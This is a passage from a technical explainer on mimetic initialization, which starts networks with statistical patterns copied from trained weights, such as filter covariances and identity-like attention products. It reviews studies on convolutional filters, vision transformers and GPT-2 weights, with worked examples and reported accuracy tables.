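# What initializing networks to resemble trained weights reveals about learned structure

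## Starting weights, pretraining and the logic of copying a pattern

Mimetic initialization sets a neural network's starting weights to statistically resemble those of a trained network. The starting weights are random and copy none of the trained values, but they share a pattern with them, such as a correlation between two matrices. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) coined the term for a recipe that made image classifiers train faster and end up more accurate. Trained networks contain a great deal of structure, and the method can help test which of it matters, which is hard to tell by inspection. If a network that starts with only one piece of that structure learns as well as one that starts from the trained weights, that piece accounts for much of the benefit of pretraining. If it learns no better than a network with ordinary random weights, either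 the benefit came from something else or the pattern was copied incorrectly.

### Weights and where they start

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, an optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error between the network's outputs and the desired ones, and repeats this many thousands of times. Pretraining is training on a large general dataset, such as the roughly one million labelled photographs of ImageNet or a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on the smaller task the network is meant for. A network trained "from scratch" skips pretraining, so its starting weights must come from somewhere else.

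Starting weights almost always come from independent random initialization, which draws each weight separately from one distribution. The two standard recipes, Xavier and Kaiming (named after Xavier Glorot and Kaiming He), differ in detail, but both control the variance of that distribution. If a unit adds up 100 inputs of variance 1, each multiplied by a weight of variance $v$, its output has variance $100v$. The signal therefore keeps its size from layer to layer when $v = 1/100$, but when $v = 1/50$ its variance doubles at every layer and grows about a millionfold over twenty layers. The gradients that the optimizer relies on can explode or vanish in the same way.

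So the usual recipes set the scale of each layer and leave every relation between weights to chance. Scale also matters less than it once did. Normalization layers in modern networks rescale the signal, and adaptive optimizers compensate for much of the rest, as Trockman and Kolter (2026) point out in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*.

### The parts that carry patterns

Most of the studies look at a handful of components. One is the depthwise convolutional filter, a small square grid of weights that slides over an image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. "Depthwise" means that each filter reads only one channel, that is, one of the many parallel feature images inside the network. A filter is then a single matrix, for instance

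$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which blurs. A layer holds hundreds of filters, and one can ask how their entries vary together. Suppose a filter had just two pixels and a trained layer held four filters, $(2,1)$, $(-2,-1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Each pixel averages zero and has variance 2.5. The covariance, the average product of the two pixels, is 2, so the covariance matrix is

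$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\2&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the weights were initialized independently, the off-diagonal entries would be zero. Sampling from a Gaussian with the covariance matrix above gives new pairs, such as $(1.4, 1.1)$, that match none of the four filters but, like them, usually have two weights of the same sign. A real $9\times 9$ filter has 81 weights, so the covariance matrix is $81\times 81$. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) measured such matrices in trained networks and used them to sample new filters, a method they called covariance transfer.

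Attention heads are the other main object of study. A transformer treats its input as a row of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), each represented by a vector. A head has a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and token $i$ reads from token $j$ with the score $x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T$. Only the query-key product $W_Q W_K^T$ enters the score. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the table of all these shares is the attention map. Take three tokens, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and ignore a scaling constant. If the query-key product is the identity matrix

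$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the first token scores the three at 1, 0 and 1, and reads 42% from itself, 16% from the second token and 42% from the third: like attends to like. If the product is instead

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

the shares become 21%, 58% and 21%. The value-projection product $W_V W_{proj}$ then sets what the head does with what it has read. If it is the identity, the head adds the weighted average of those tokens to the reader; if it is minus the identity, the head subtracts it.

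These formulas don't depend on the order of the tokens, so designers add to each token a vector that encodes its position, called a position embedding. Sinusoidal embeddings, built from sine and cosine waves, give nearby positions similar vectors. Combined with an identity-like query-key product, they make each token attend mostly to its neighbours.

After attention, each token passes by itself through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), $y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero. With two inputs and three hidden units the matrices might be

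$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the first and third rows of $W_1$ and the first and third columns of $W_2$ moves a network's weights without changing the function it computes. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues many such symmetries, including reordering units and, before some normalization layers, rescaling. Comparing the weights at the same position in two networks therefore means little. Covariances across all the filters in a layer can be compared between networks because they do not change when the filters are reordered, and so can a head's query-key product, which does not change when the head's internal coordinates do.

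### Two things pretraining might do

The current hypothesis behind this work is that pretraining does two separable things. It stores knowledge, and it leaves the weights at a point from which further training goes well. Trockman and Kolter put it this way in their MLP paper and trace the idea to *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022).

LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations) is a small logic puzzle. The input is a shuffled list of clauses such as $c=+b$; $a=+1$; $b=-a$, and the network must give the value of every variable (here $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$). Later theoretical work, such as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), treats the task as a model of state tracking. Zhang and colleagues used chains of twelve variables, supplied the answers for only the first six during training, and tested on all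 twelve. BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, did far better on the last six variables than the same architecture started from random weights, and it needed far fewer passes through the data.

This is odd, since the puzzles look nothing like BERT's training text. Zhang and colleagues replaced the symbols "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens and performance did not change, so BERT's earlier exposure to those symbols probably doesn't explain the result. In the pretrained model's attention maps, they found two conspicuous kinds of head. "Manipulation" heads read from adjacent tokens, which lets them move a value from one side of a clause to the other. "Association" heads read from other occurrences of the same token, which links the $a$ in one clause to the $a$ in another.

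To test whether these heads explained the advantage, the researchers trained a fresh network to reproduce their attention patterns. In every layer they picked two heads at random, fed in sequences of random tokens, and trained the network until those heads' attention maps matched two targets, measuring the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard distance between distributions). In the manipulation target, each token attends to itself and the two tokens on either side, with weights in the proportion 1, 2, 4, 2, 1. The association target is 1 wherever two different positions hold the same token and 0 elsewhere, with each row rescaled to sum to one. The other heads had no target. The network had seen no text or puzzles at that point, yet it went on to recover much of pretrained BERT's advantage on LEGO. Like pretrained BERT, it also avoided the shortcut of working out the last variable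 by counting minus signs, which randomly started networks fell into.

The result is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues give learning curves but no single figure for how much of the gap closed, and accuracies varied noticeably between runs. More importantly, LEGO needs exactly the two operations they installed. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) credits the simplicity of the task with making the two patterns visible. The same team's results on real text were more mixed. They built a BERT variant in which convolutions and fixed maps replaced all learned attention, and pretrained it in the normal way. It ended with a validation loss of 1.66, against 1.49 for standard BERT, and scored 82.5 on a question-answering test, against 88.2. Adding three learned heads to each layer, where standard BERT has twelve, brought the figures to 1.47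 and 88.1, so simple patterns could replace most of BERT's attention heads but not all of them.

The "mimicking initialization" still involved training, though only on random tokens. Trockman and Kolter removed that step by directly setting the weights so that the query-key product is close to the identity and the value-projection product is close to minus the identity. This is a cleaner test, because whatever such a network gains cannot have come from data it has seen. It does not settle how to distinguish knowledge from a good starting point. The rule "read from other copies of the same word" is arguably a small piece of knowledge about language, but it could also be considered a good starting point. In practice, these studies count anything that fits into a short formula or a few statistics as "initialization".

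### What there is to copy

Between random weights and a full copy lie several intermediate steps, and it helps to put them in order.

| Copied | What the new network gets | What it goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One factor per layer | Everything else |
| Mean and spread | Two numbers per weight matrix | Any relation between weights |
| Singular-value profile | How strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions | Which directions those are |
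| Covariance | The stretching and the input directions | The individual filters or units |
| Correlation between matrices | How two matrices fit together, such as query and key | The rest of what each matrix holds |
| Attention maps | Where every token reads from, for each input | The features that tokens carry |
| Whole layers | All the trained values | Nothing, within those layers |

For a layer with 256 filters of $9\times 9$ pixels, the mean and spread are 2 numbers, the singular values are 81, the covariance is 3,321 and the full set of weights is 20,736. Any weight matrix with $n$ rows factors as $W = USV^T$, where $S$ holds the singular values and $U$ and $V$ hold directions, and the covariance is $\frac{1}{n}VS^2V^T$. The covariance therefore keeps the singular values and $V$ but discards $U$. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) proposed a related experiment that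 starts from only the largest singular values and their directions.

Further down the table the order is looser. A correlation between two matrices can be as simple as their product resembling the identity, whereas attention maps carry a lot of information. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) counts about ten million attention values per image in a large model. Steps can also be combined. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) copied exact weights up to a chosen depth and only means and variances above it, to find where in the network exact values matter.

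The effect of weight scale can be mistaken for the effect of learned structure. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, pretrained a small convolutional network to memorize random labels and then trained it to memorize a different set. After a short warm-up, each epoch of pretraining saved about one epoch of training on the second set. The last layer's weights grew almost 24-fold during pretraining, and shrinking them back to their original size eliminated that layer's benefit. The weights in the convolutional layers barely grew, and these layers' benefit survived rescaling. Part of it remained even when Yu and Guth kept only the weights' covariance. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, had already corrected for scale. In a network with a single convolutional layer, they found that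 filters redrawn from the learned covariance sped up later training as much as the learned filters themselves, within measurement error.

### The recovered share

The recovered share is a convenient summary of such experiments. It is an initialization's gain over random weights divided by full pretraining's gain over random weights.

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{copied pattern} - \text{random}}{\text{pretrained} - \text{random}}$$

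Suppose a network reaches 80% accuracy from random weights, 90% after pretraining and 86% from a copied pattern. The copied pattern provides 6 of the 10 points gained from pretraining, a share of 60%. In a real experiment, Li and colleagues gave a new vision transformer only the attention maps of a pretrained one. Accuracy on ImageNet was 83.0% with training from scratch, 85.7% with fine-tuning of all the pretrained weights and 85.1% with the copied maps, a share of 78%.

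The share of pretraining's gain that comes from copying means and variances is an unreliable measure when pretraining itself helps little. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, starting some of them from independent random weights with the mean and variance of each pretrained layer. With 10,000 training images, the scores were 93.3 (random), 94.4 (mean and variance) and 94.8 (pretrained), a share of 73%. With 50,000 images, the share was half. With 100,000, the scores were 95.9, 95.8 and 96.0, which gives a share of minus 100%, a meaningless figure because pretraining added only 0.1 points. Raghu and colleagues saw the clearest benefit of their scheme in training speed rather than in the final score, so the choice of measure matters too. The result also does not carry over to every dataset. *Targeted transfer learning to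 improve performance in small medical physics datasets* (2019) repeated the comparison on a small dataset, where full pretrained weights clearly beat copied means and variances.

A high share shows that the pattern is enough to produce the gain, but it does not show that the pretrained network performs well because of the pattern or uses it in the same way. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the student networks had their teacher's attention maps but learned noticeably different features. Combining the predictions of a fine-tuned teacher with those of a student trained to imitate its maps raised accuracy to 86.3%, higher than either reached alone.

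A low share shows even less, only that this pattern, copied in this way into this network, was not enough. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attention-map experiment with 20 pretrained models from 11 families. Seven families helped the student, but the other four made it worse than training from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. The attention maps from those four were still useful, but the teachers had architectural parts that the standard student lacked, such as learned multipliers on the output of each layer. When Qin and colleagues gave the student the same parts, randomly initialized, the maps helped in all four families, even though a student with those parts and no maps did worse than a standard one.

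## Patterns measured in trained weights

Researchers have to find a pattern in trained weights before they can copy it into an initialization. The known patterns come from samples ranging from a single pretrained network to more than a billion filters, and several of the descriptions are based on looking at plots rather than on a score.

### Large convolutional filters

Trockman and colleagues computed the filter covariance of each layer in trained ConvMixers and ConvNeXts, two convolutional architectures with large depthwise filters, typically $7\times 7$ or $9\times 9$ pixels. Each row of a $9\times 9$ filter's covariance matrix can be reshaped into a $9\times 9$ image showing how one pixel varies with all the others. Each image has a positive patch around that pixel and a negative patch in the centre.

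A filter of three pixels in a row is enough to reproduce this. Suppose a layer holds the filters $(-1,2,-1)$ and $(1,-2,1)$, which respond to a bright or dark spot, and $(-1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, which respond to an edge. Their covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left pixel's row is $(1,-1,0)$ and the right pixel's row is $(0,-1,1)$, so the positive entry moves with the pixel while the negative one stays in the middle. The centre also has the largest variance, as it often does in the real networks. A layer full of spot and edge detectors would therefore produce roughly the measured covariance, although other mixtures of filters could too.

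Trockman and colleagues saw this layout across both architectures and several datasets and patch sizes. In early layers, the pattern is concentrated in the middle of the filter. With depth, it becomes more diffuse and the overall variance tends to grow. These trends break down towards the last layer. They trained most of their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. ConvMixers trained on ImageNet have finer structure in the later layers, including a checkerboard pattern.

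### A short list of shapes

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million depthwise filters of each of two sizes from public ImageNet models. They trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to a single number and reconstruct the filter from it. Decoding evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 produced a continuous series of typical filters, in which the researchers labelled ten recurring shapes by hand. Most are a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bump minus a wide one, which gives a bright centre with a dark surround), its negative, or derivatives of the two, which look like edge detectors. The rest are crosses, for which the team has no exact formula.

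A filter counted as classified if its cosine dissimilarity to the nearest decoded filter was below 0.3. Under the usual definition, this means a correlation above 0.7, so a classified filter may share only about half its variance with the decoded filter. A random $7\times 7$ filter would almost never meet this threshold, but 97% of the filters in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny did, as did 95% in ConvNeXt Tiny, 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in a ConvMixer, whose filters were noisier. The team could not recognize any shapes in the filters of ordinary convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet, which have a separate filter for each pair of input and output channels.

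Babaiee and colleagues suggest that the shapes become more pronounced as models improve. Their figures support this between some architectures, but not within three model families. Among ConvNeXtV2 models trained on the standard ImageNet, the classified share falls from 97% in Tiny to 93% in Base, 91% in Large and 82% in Huge, while accuracy rises from 83.0% in Tiny to 86.3% in Huge. The larger HorNets and MogaNets (another depthwise family) also have lower shares than the small ones.

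In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) tested how few filter shapes a trained network needs. They replaced every depthwise filter with the closest match of the form $af+b$, where $f$ comes from a small set of candidates and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to each filter. For example, the three-pixel filter $(1,4,1)$ equals $1\cdot(-1,2,-1)+2$. They began with 50 candidates, evenly spaced along an autoencoder's series, and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal hurt ConvNeXtV2 Tiny least. A second search around the ten best survivors left eight. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent after the replacement, with no further training.

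| Candidate filters | ConvNeXtV2 Tiny (6,624 filters) | ConvNeXtV2 Huge (49,632 filters) | HorNet Tiny (11,488 filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 83.0 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| 50, evenly spaced | 75.4 | 84.0 | 79.4 |
| 25, evenly spaced | 66.9 | 80.4 | 78.3 |
| 10, evenly spaced | 1.0 | 2.0 | 66.3 |
| 8, chosen by search | 76.7 | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, random | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.96 |

With random filters as a control, and $a$ and $b$ chosen just as freely, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, so the filters' shapes must carry most of the information. The eight chosen filters also work in HorNet, although the search used only ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. Using them lowers accuracy by 3.5 points in the largest model and 6.3 in the two smaller ones. The layers that mix channels, which hold most of a network's weights, kept all their trained values, so the experiment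 concerns only the spatial part of what the network learned.

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) fits the eight filters with idealized ones from scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to view an image at different levels of blur. Six of the eight are approximately first derivatives at fine scales, and networks with the idealized filters do almost as well as networks with learned ones. The group that identified the eight filters had already proposed, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), that depthwise filters tend towards the same general sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

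### Filters across tasks

The broadest evidence on that last point comes from a study of smaller filters, *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022). It collected 1.46 billion $3\times 3$ filters from 647 public models, most of them trained by other people, covering 71 datasets and 11 tasks. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each filter by its largest absolute weight to remove scale, then found its coefficients along nine principal components, the directions in which filters vary most. They compared the distributions of these coefficients between groups of models using a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

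Filters from classifiers, object detectors and image generators had similar distributions, and so did filters from models trained on faces, art or astronomical images. Layers at different depths also differed little, with the largest shifts in the first and last tenths of a network.

Most of these networks had moved away from their random starting weights, and in much the same direction, so their similar distributions are unlikely to be left over from initialization. Purely random filters would give each of the nine components about 11% of the variance. One group of outliers, the discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones, came close to that, with shares from 13% down to 10%. In the whole collection, the shares ran from 40% down to 2%.

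The agreement is somewhat less convincing because more than half of the models are ImageNet classifiers and some categories contain only one model. Models for detection or segmentation also usually have a classifier built in, so Gavrikov and Keuper were partly comparing classifiers with classifiers. Medical models stood out because many of their deeper layers consisted largely of near-zero filters.

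### Attention products and the amount of data

Trockman and Kolter plotted the query-key and value-projection products from the attention layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers and three heads per layer. Many query-key products had a clearly positive diagonal, while the value-projection products tended to have a negative one. Both patterns weakened in deeper layers. Vision transformers of other sizes showed similar patterns.

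Each head in this model has 64 internal dimensions, so suppose the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are random with variance $1/64$. If the two matrices are independent, every entry of $W_QW_K^T$ has mean zero and standard deviation 0.125. If they are the same matrix, the diagonal entries average 1, while the others still scatter around zero by about 0.125. Trained heads lie between these cases, and Trockman and Kolter describe $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as roughly "the same" random matrix.

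In a pretrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the diagonals were less regular and the signs were often reversed. A head with both signs reversed tends to attend less to tokens that resemble the current one, and to add what it reads rather than subtract it. Trockman and Kolter report the reversal without explaining it. It shows that attention layers don't always end up with the same signs, but the comparison rests on one language model, which differs from the vision models in its data, its training objective and parts of its architecture.

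A ViT-Tiny trained only on CIFAR-10 had no such prominent diagonals. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has 1.2 million, which suggests that the pattern needs a lot of data to emerge. ImageNet's larger images, greater number of classes, or additional weight updates could also explain the difference, since one pass through ImageNet contains as many updates as 24 passes through CIFAR-10 at the same batch size.

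Convolutional filters provide a second, slightly better controlled comparison. Babaiee and colleagues trained a 32-layer ConvMixer on just ten ImageNet classes, for 200 epochs (full passes through the data) and without regularization, and its filters had no clear shapes. Because the images came from ImageNet itself, image size is an unlikely explanation for the missing shapes. But the team deliberately pushed the network to memorize its training set, so overfitting, too little data, or both could be the cause. Filters from the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 had no clear shapes either.

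This seems to clash with the structured covariances that Trockman and colleagues found in ConvMixers trained on CIFAR-10, but the networks and the method were different. A covariance averages over all the filters in a layer, so it can reveal a tendency that noise obscures in individual filters.

Pretraining on more data than the standard ImageNet has no consistent effect on the share of classified filters. The larger ImageNet-22k raised the share from 91% to 97% in ConvNeXtV2 Large, but in the original ConvNeXt Tiny the share was 88% with ImageNet-22k and 95% with the standard ImageNet. Filters from larger datasets did generally work better in other networks when Babaiee and colleagues transferred frozen filters between networks trained on six image datasets, and from networks trained on ImageNet, even when the datasets' images had little in common.

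The small vision transformer gains several points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Trockman and Kolter install the diagonals before training. CIFAR-10 is apparently too small for the network to learn the pattern on its own, yet the network still benefits from it, as one would expect if part of pretraining's value lies in the starting point it provides.

### Ten thousand small networks

To study MLPs, Trockman and Kolter trained about 10,000 tiny ConvNeXts on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Each network had three or four layers and at most about 10,000 weights. They put all the entries of an MLP's $W_1$ and $W_2$ in one list and measured how each pair of entries varied together across the networks.

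Covariance can be computed within one network, with its filters or units as the samples, or across a population, with whole networks as the samples. The population covariance can reveal relations that are not visible within any single network. For example, suppose the weights from one input to three hidden units are $(0.4, 0.5, 0.6)$ in one network and $(-0.6, -0.5, -0.4)$ in another. Within each network, the shared offset of plus or minus 0.5 is the mean, which the covariance calculation subtracts. Across the two networks, the weights of the first two units rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.25.

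Trockman and Kolter suggest that each row or column of a trained matrix has its own small mean, positive in some networks and negative in others, while the matrix as a whole still averages zero. Such means would appear as stripes, and the measured matrices had stripes, which were stronger in $W_1$ than in $W_2$.

The regular spacing of these patterns partly follows from symmetry. Hidden units can be reordered freely, so averaging over thousands of networks removes anything specific to a single unit and leaves only relations that hold between any two units. Such a relation has the same strength for every pair, so it repeats at regular intervals down the matrix. The population method is therefore good at finding shared offsets but misses specialized units, which a covariance within one network can still detect.

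Small vision transformers had the same stripes, and their $W_1$ and $W_2$ were also negatively correlated, much like the value and projection matrices in attention. The ConvNeXts lacked this negative correlation. It is hard to check for either pattern in networks of practical size with the same method. One MLP in the smallest of these small models has 1,024 weights, and so about half a million covariances. One MLP in a standard ViT-Tiny has about 295,000 weights and more than 40 billion covariances, and the method would need thousands of separately trained copies of the network.

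### Scale and effective rank in GPT-2 models

The evidence on language models is mostly about singular values. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, examined eleven public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) with GPT-2's architecture. Two are English, two Russian, and one each Vietnamese, Chinese, Portuguese, Japanese and Turkish; the last two generate poems and stories. They used two measures. The Frobenius norm is the overall size of a matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_i$:

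$$\|W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

The effective rank is the number of directions that carry substantial weight. It turns the singular values into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\operatorname{erank}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the norm is $\sqrt{22}\approx 4.7$. The shares are $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac18$, their entropy is 1.21, and the effective rank is $e^{1.21}\approx 3.4$. The effective rank would be 4 if all four values were equal and 1 if only one were nonzero. Doubling the matrix doubles the norm but doesn't change the effective rank, which depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values.

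Garbers and Oh found the clearest trends in the two matrices that write results back into a token's vector, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix. These matrices' norms rose almost linearly with depth, while their effective rank dropped in the last few layers, so late layers write more strongly but along fewer directions. The matrices that read from the token's vector showed the same trends, but more weakly.

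The shared trends were easiest to see after Garbers and Oh standardized each model's values by subtracting the model's average and dividing by its spread. The checkpoints are therefore more alike in how their layers compare with one another than in absolute sizes. The similarity across languages, tokenizers and model sizes is still notable because GPT-2's usual starting weights have no such trend with depth. But all eleven models share one architecture, and Garbers and Oh identified the trends from plots without a statistical test.

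### Cause, companion or by-product

A pattern that recurs in good networks may be one of the reasons they perform well, or it may merely accompany good performance because long training on plenty of data produces both. The optimizer may also produce the pattern whatever the task. Weight decay, a standard addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero, provides a simple example. Suppose a network's output depends only on the product of two weights $u$ and $v$, and the task requires $uv=6$. Weight decay penalizes $u^2+v^2$, which is 37 for $(6,1)$, 13 for $(3,2)$ and 12 when both weights are $\sqrt6$. Training will therefore tend to make the two weights equal, and someone inspecting many such networks would consistently find this equality even though it has no effect on what the networks compute.

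Recurrence alone does not show that a pattern is useful to a network. Gavrikov and Keuper retrained several networks on CIFAR-10 with new random seeds and got almost identical filter distributions for most of them, but a by-product of the optimizer would recur just as reliably. Replacing trained filters with eight templates is more informative, since it shows that the trained network depends on filters of roughly these shapes. However, the rest of that network had adapted to those shapes during training, so the test does not show whether a new network would learn better by starting with them.

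Garbers and Oh started new language models with the depth trends already in their weights. Training partly overwrote the imposed values and moved the models towards the curves seen in other trained networks, though some differences between the starting schemes remained. At least for these coarse trends, training tends to arrive at the pattern, but models that started with it did no better overall than models with standard starting weights.

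## Drawing new weights from measured statistics

Several groups have measured statistics in a trained network and then drawn new weights that share only those statistics. These range from a covariance matrix for each layer to two numbers for each weight matrix.

### Filters drawn from a covariance

In covariance transfer, Trockman and colleagues treat each layer of depthwise filters separately. If layer $i$ of the trained network has $H$ filters $F_{i1},\dots,F_{iH}$, they write each filter as a vector, compute the mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$ of these vectors, and draw the new filters $F'_{ij}$ from the matching Gaussian:

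$$\Sigma_i=\operatorname{Cov}\big[\operatorname{vec}(F_{i1}),\dots,\operatorname{vec}(F_{iH})\big],\qquad \operatorname{vec}(F'_{ij})\sim\mathcal N(\mu_i,\Sigma_i).$$

A mean of zero works about as well. Each new filter is then the sum of all the trained filters, each multiplied by its own random number, divided by $\sqrt H$. For example, the two-pixel filters $(2,1)$, $(-2,-1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ and the random numbers 1.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 give the new filter $(1.8, 1.2)$.

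The main test used a ConvMixer with eight layers of 256 filters each on CIFAR-10. Only the depthwise filters had special starting values, and the other weights started at random. In some runs the depthwise filters trained along with the other weights, and in others they stayed frozen. Freezing them makes the test harder because training cannot correct a bad draw. The table gives accuracy in percent for $9\times 9$ filters, averaged over three runs.

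| Filters | Epochs | Random | Covariance from the same architecture | Covariance from a network with 32 filters per layer | Copies of the trained filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 20 | 89.26 | 89.70 | 90.22 | 90.14 |
| Trainable | 200 | 92.65 | 92.53 | 92.85 | 92.62 |
| Frozen | 20 | 84.97 | 88.18 | 89.67 | 89.50 |
| Frozen | 200 | 90.04 | 91.34 | 92.00 | 92.05 |

With frozen filters, the covariance from the same architecture recovers 71% of the trained filters' benefit after 20 epochs and 65% after 200. With trainable filters, it adds about half a point after 20 epochs and nothing after 200. Copies of the trained filters don't help by then either, so there is no benefit to recover. The covariance also helps more when the filters are larger. After 20 epochs, it adds 0.6 points for frozen $3\times 3$ filters and 4.3 for $15\times 15$ ones.

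On ImageNet, Trockman and colleagues trained three networks for 50 epochs in this way. With frozen filters, those drawn from the covariance gave 82% to 96% of the benefit of copied filters. With trainable filters, a 24-layer ConvMixer gained 1.2 points over random filters, but ConvNeXt-Atto, a small ConvNeXt, lost 1.1 points, and it lost 2.0 when it started from copies of its own trained filters. Filters that work well when frozen are therefore not always a good starting point for further training.

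### Why smaller sources worked better

In all four rows of the table, the covariance from a network with 32 filters per layer beat the one from the full-width network. The best source for a 32-layer ConvMixer was also smaller, with only eight layers, and Trockman and colleagues interpolated between its covariance matrices to fill the extra layers. They call these results surprising and don't explain them, but their other findings suggest some reasons.

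A covariance measured on 32 filters has at most 31 independent directions, whereas a $9\times 9$ filter has 81. Filters drawn from it can only combine the directions that the narrow network used. The 256 filters of the wide network span all 81 directions, probably including some in which they differ only because of noise left over from their random start. Measuring the covariance on the narrow network would then remove some of this noise. This would explain why the narrow network had no consistent advantage as a source for $3\times 3$ filters, since 32 filters are enough to span all nine directions. It also fits another experiment, in which Trockman and colleagues simplified the measured covariance. They assumed that the covariance of two pixels is a factor for their rows times a factor for their columns, both taken from a single $9\times 9$ table. This reduced the covariance from 3,321 numbers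 to at most 81, and accuracy rose slightly.

The effect of depth may arise because very deep sources are poorly trained. With standard starting weights, a 32-layer ConvMixer reached 65.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while a 24-layer one reached 67.8%. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

Covariances also transferred between networks that differ in other ways. A ConvMixer with $2\times 2$ patches did better with covariances from a ConvMixer with single-pixel patches than with covariances from another $2\times 2$ one, though the reverse swap lowered accuracy. Networks for CIFAR-10 did better still with covariances from ConvMixers trained on ImageNet. Trockman and colleagues conclude that the best covariance may be "model independent", and they then wrote a formula for a covariance that requires no trained network.

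There is good evidence that a covariance can move between networks of different shapes with little loss, but weaker evidence that a smaller source is better in general. In the 50-epoch ImageNet runs, sources with an eighth of the width did slightly worse than full-width sources in all three networks, whether or not the filters were frozen. ConvNeXt-Atto gave mixed results even on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result is roughly what one would expect if a narrow source helps by removing noise, since a large dataset gives a wide network enough examples to learn real structure in more directions.

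### A covariance that comes from the images

Networks of different shapes may have similar covariances because they learn from similar images. Maennel and colleagues proved a version of this for the first layer of networks trained on random labels. Such labels have no relation to the images, so the only regularities a network can learn are those in the images.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and that the starting weights favour no direction. After training on random labels, the covariance of the first-layer weights then has the same principal directions as the covariance of the inputs. The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an input has two pixels that vary independently, with variances 4 and 1. Flipping the sign of the second pixel in every input doesn't change the distribution of the data. Flipping the sign of the second weight doesn't change the distribution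 of the starting weights either, and the random labels don't depend on the pixels. Training therefore produces the weights $(a,b)$ as often as $(a,-b)$. The products $ab$ and $-ab$ cancel on average, so the two weights are uncorrelated, just like the two pixels. The argument holds for any learning rate, any number of labels and any layers above the first.

Symmetry does not determine how strongly the weights vary along each direction. In the experiments, the weights' variance along a direction first rose with the data's variance along it and then fell. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without proof, that gradient descent learns faster along directions where the data vary more, but that the strongest directions would dominate the others if training did not compensate. The principal directions of the weights and the data still roughly matched in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with real labels,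 even though photographs are not Gaussian and ordinary labels are not random. This may be because a patch of $3\times 3$ pixels is nearly independent of what the whole photograph depicts.

This makes it possible to compute starting weights from unlabelled images. Maennel and colleagues found the principal directions of small image patches, scaled them by plausible amounts and used them as the first layer's filters. They then passed the images through that layer and repeated the procedure on its outputs to set the next one. After 100 training steps on CIFAR-10, a network with three convolutional layers reached 31% test accuracy from random weights. Setting one, two or three layers in this way raised that to 33%, 37% and 40%. After 1,000 steps the advantage had shrunk to three points (56% against 53%). The computed weights did as well as three layers copied from a network trained on random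 labels, so a statistic of the data could replace pretraining in this case, though it was an easy one because the pretraining had no real labels to learn from.

Reusing exact weights can also slow later training, as happened in some set-ups after pretraining on random labels. Maennel and colleagues traced this to the later layers, where many units had become so specialized that they stopped responding once the task changed. The effect was weaker in wider networks.

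### Redrawing a whole network

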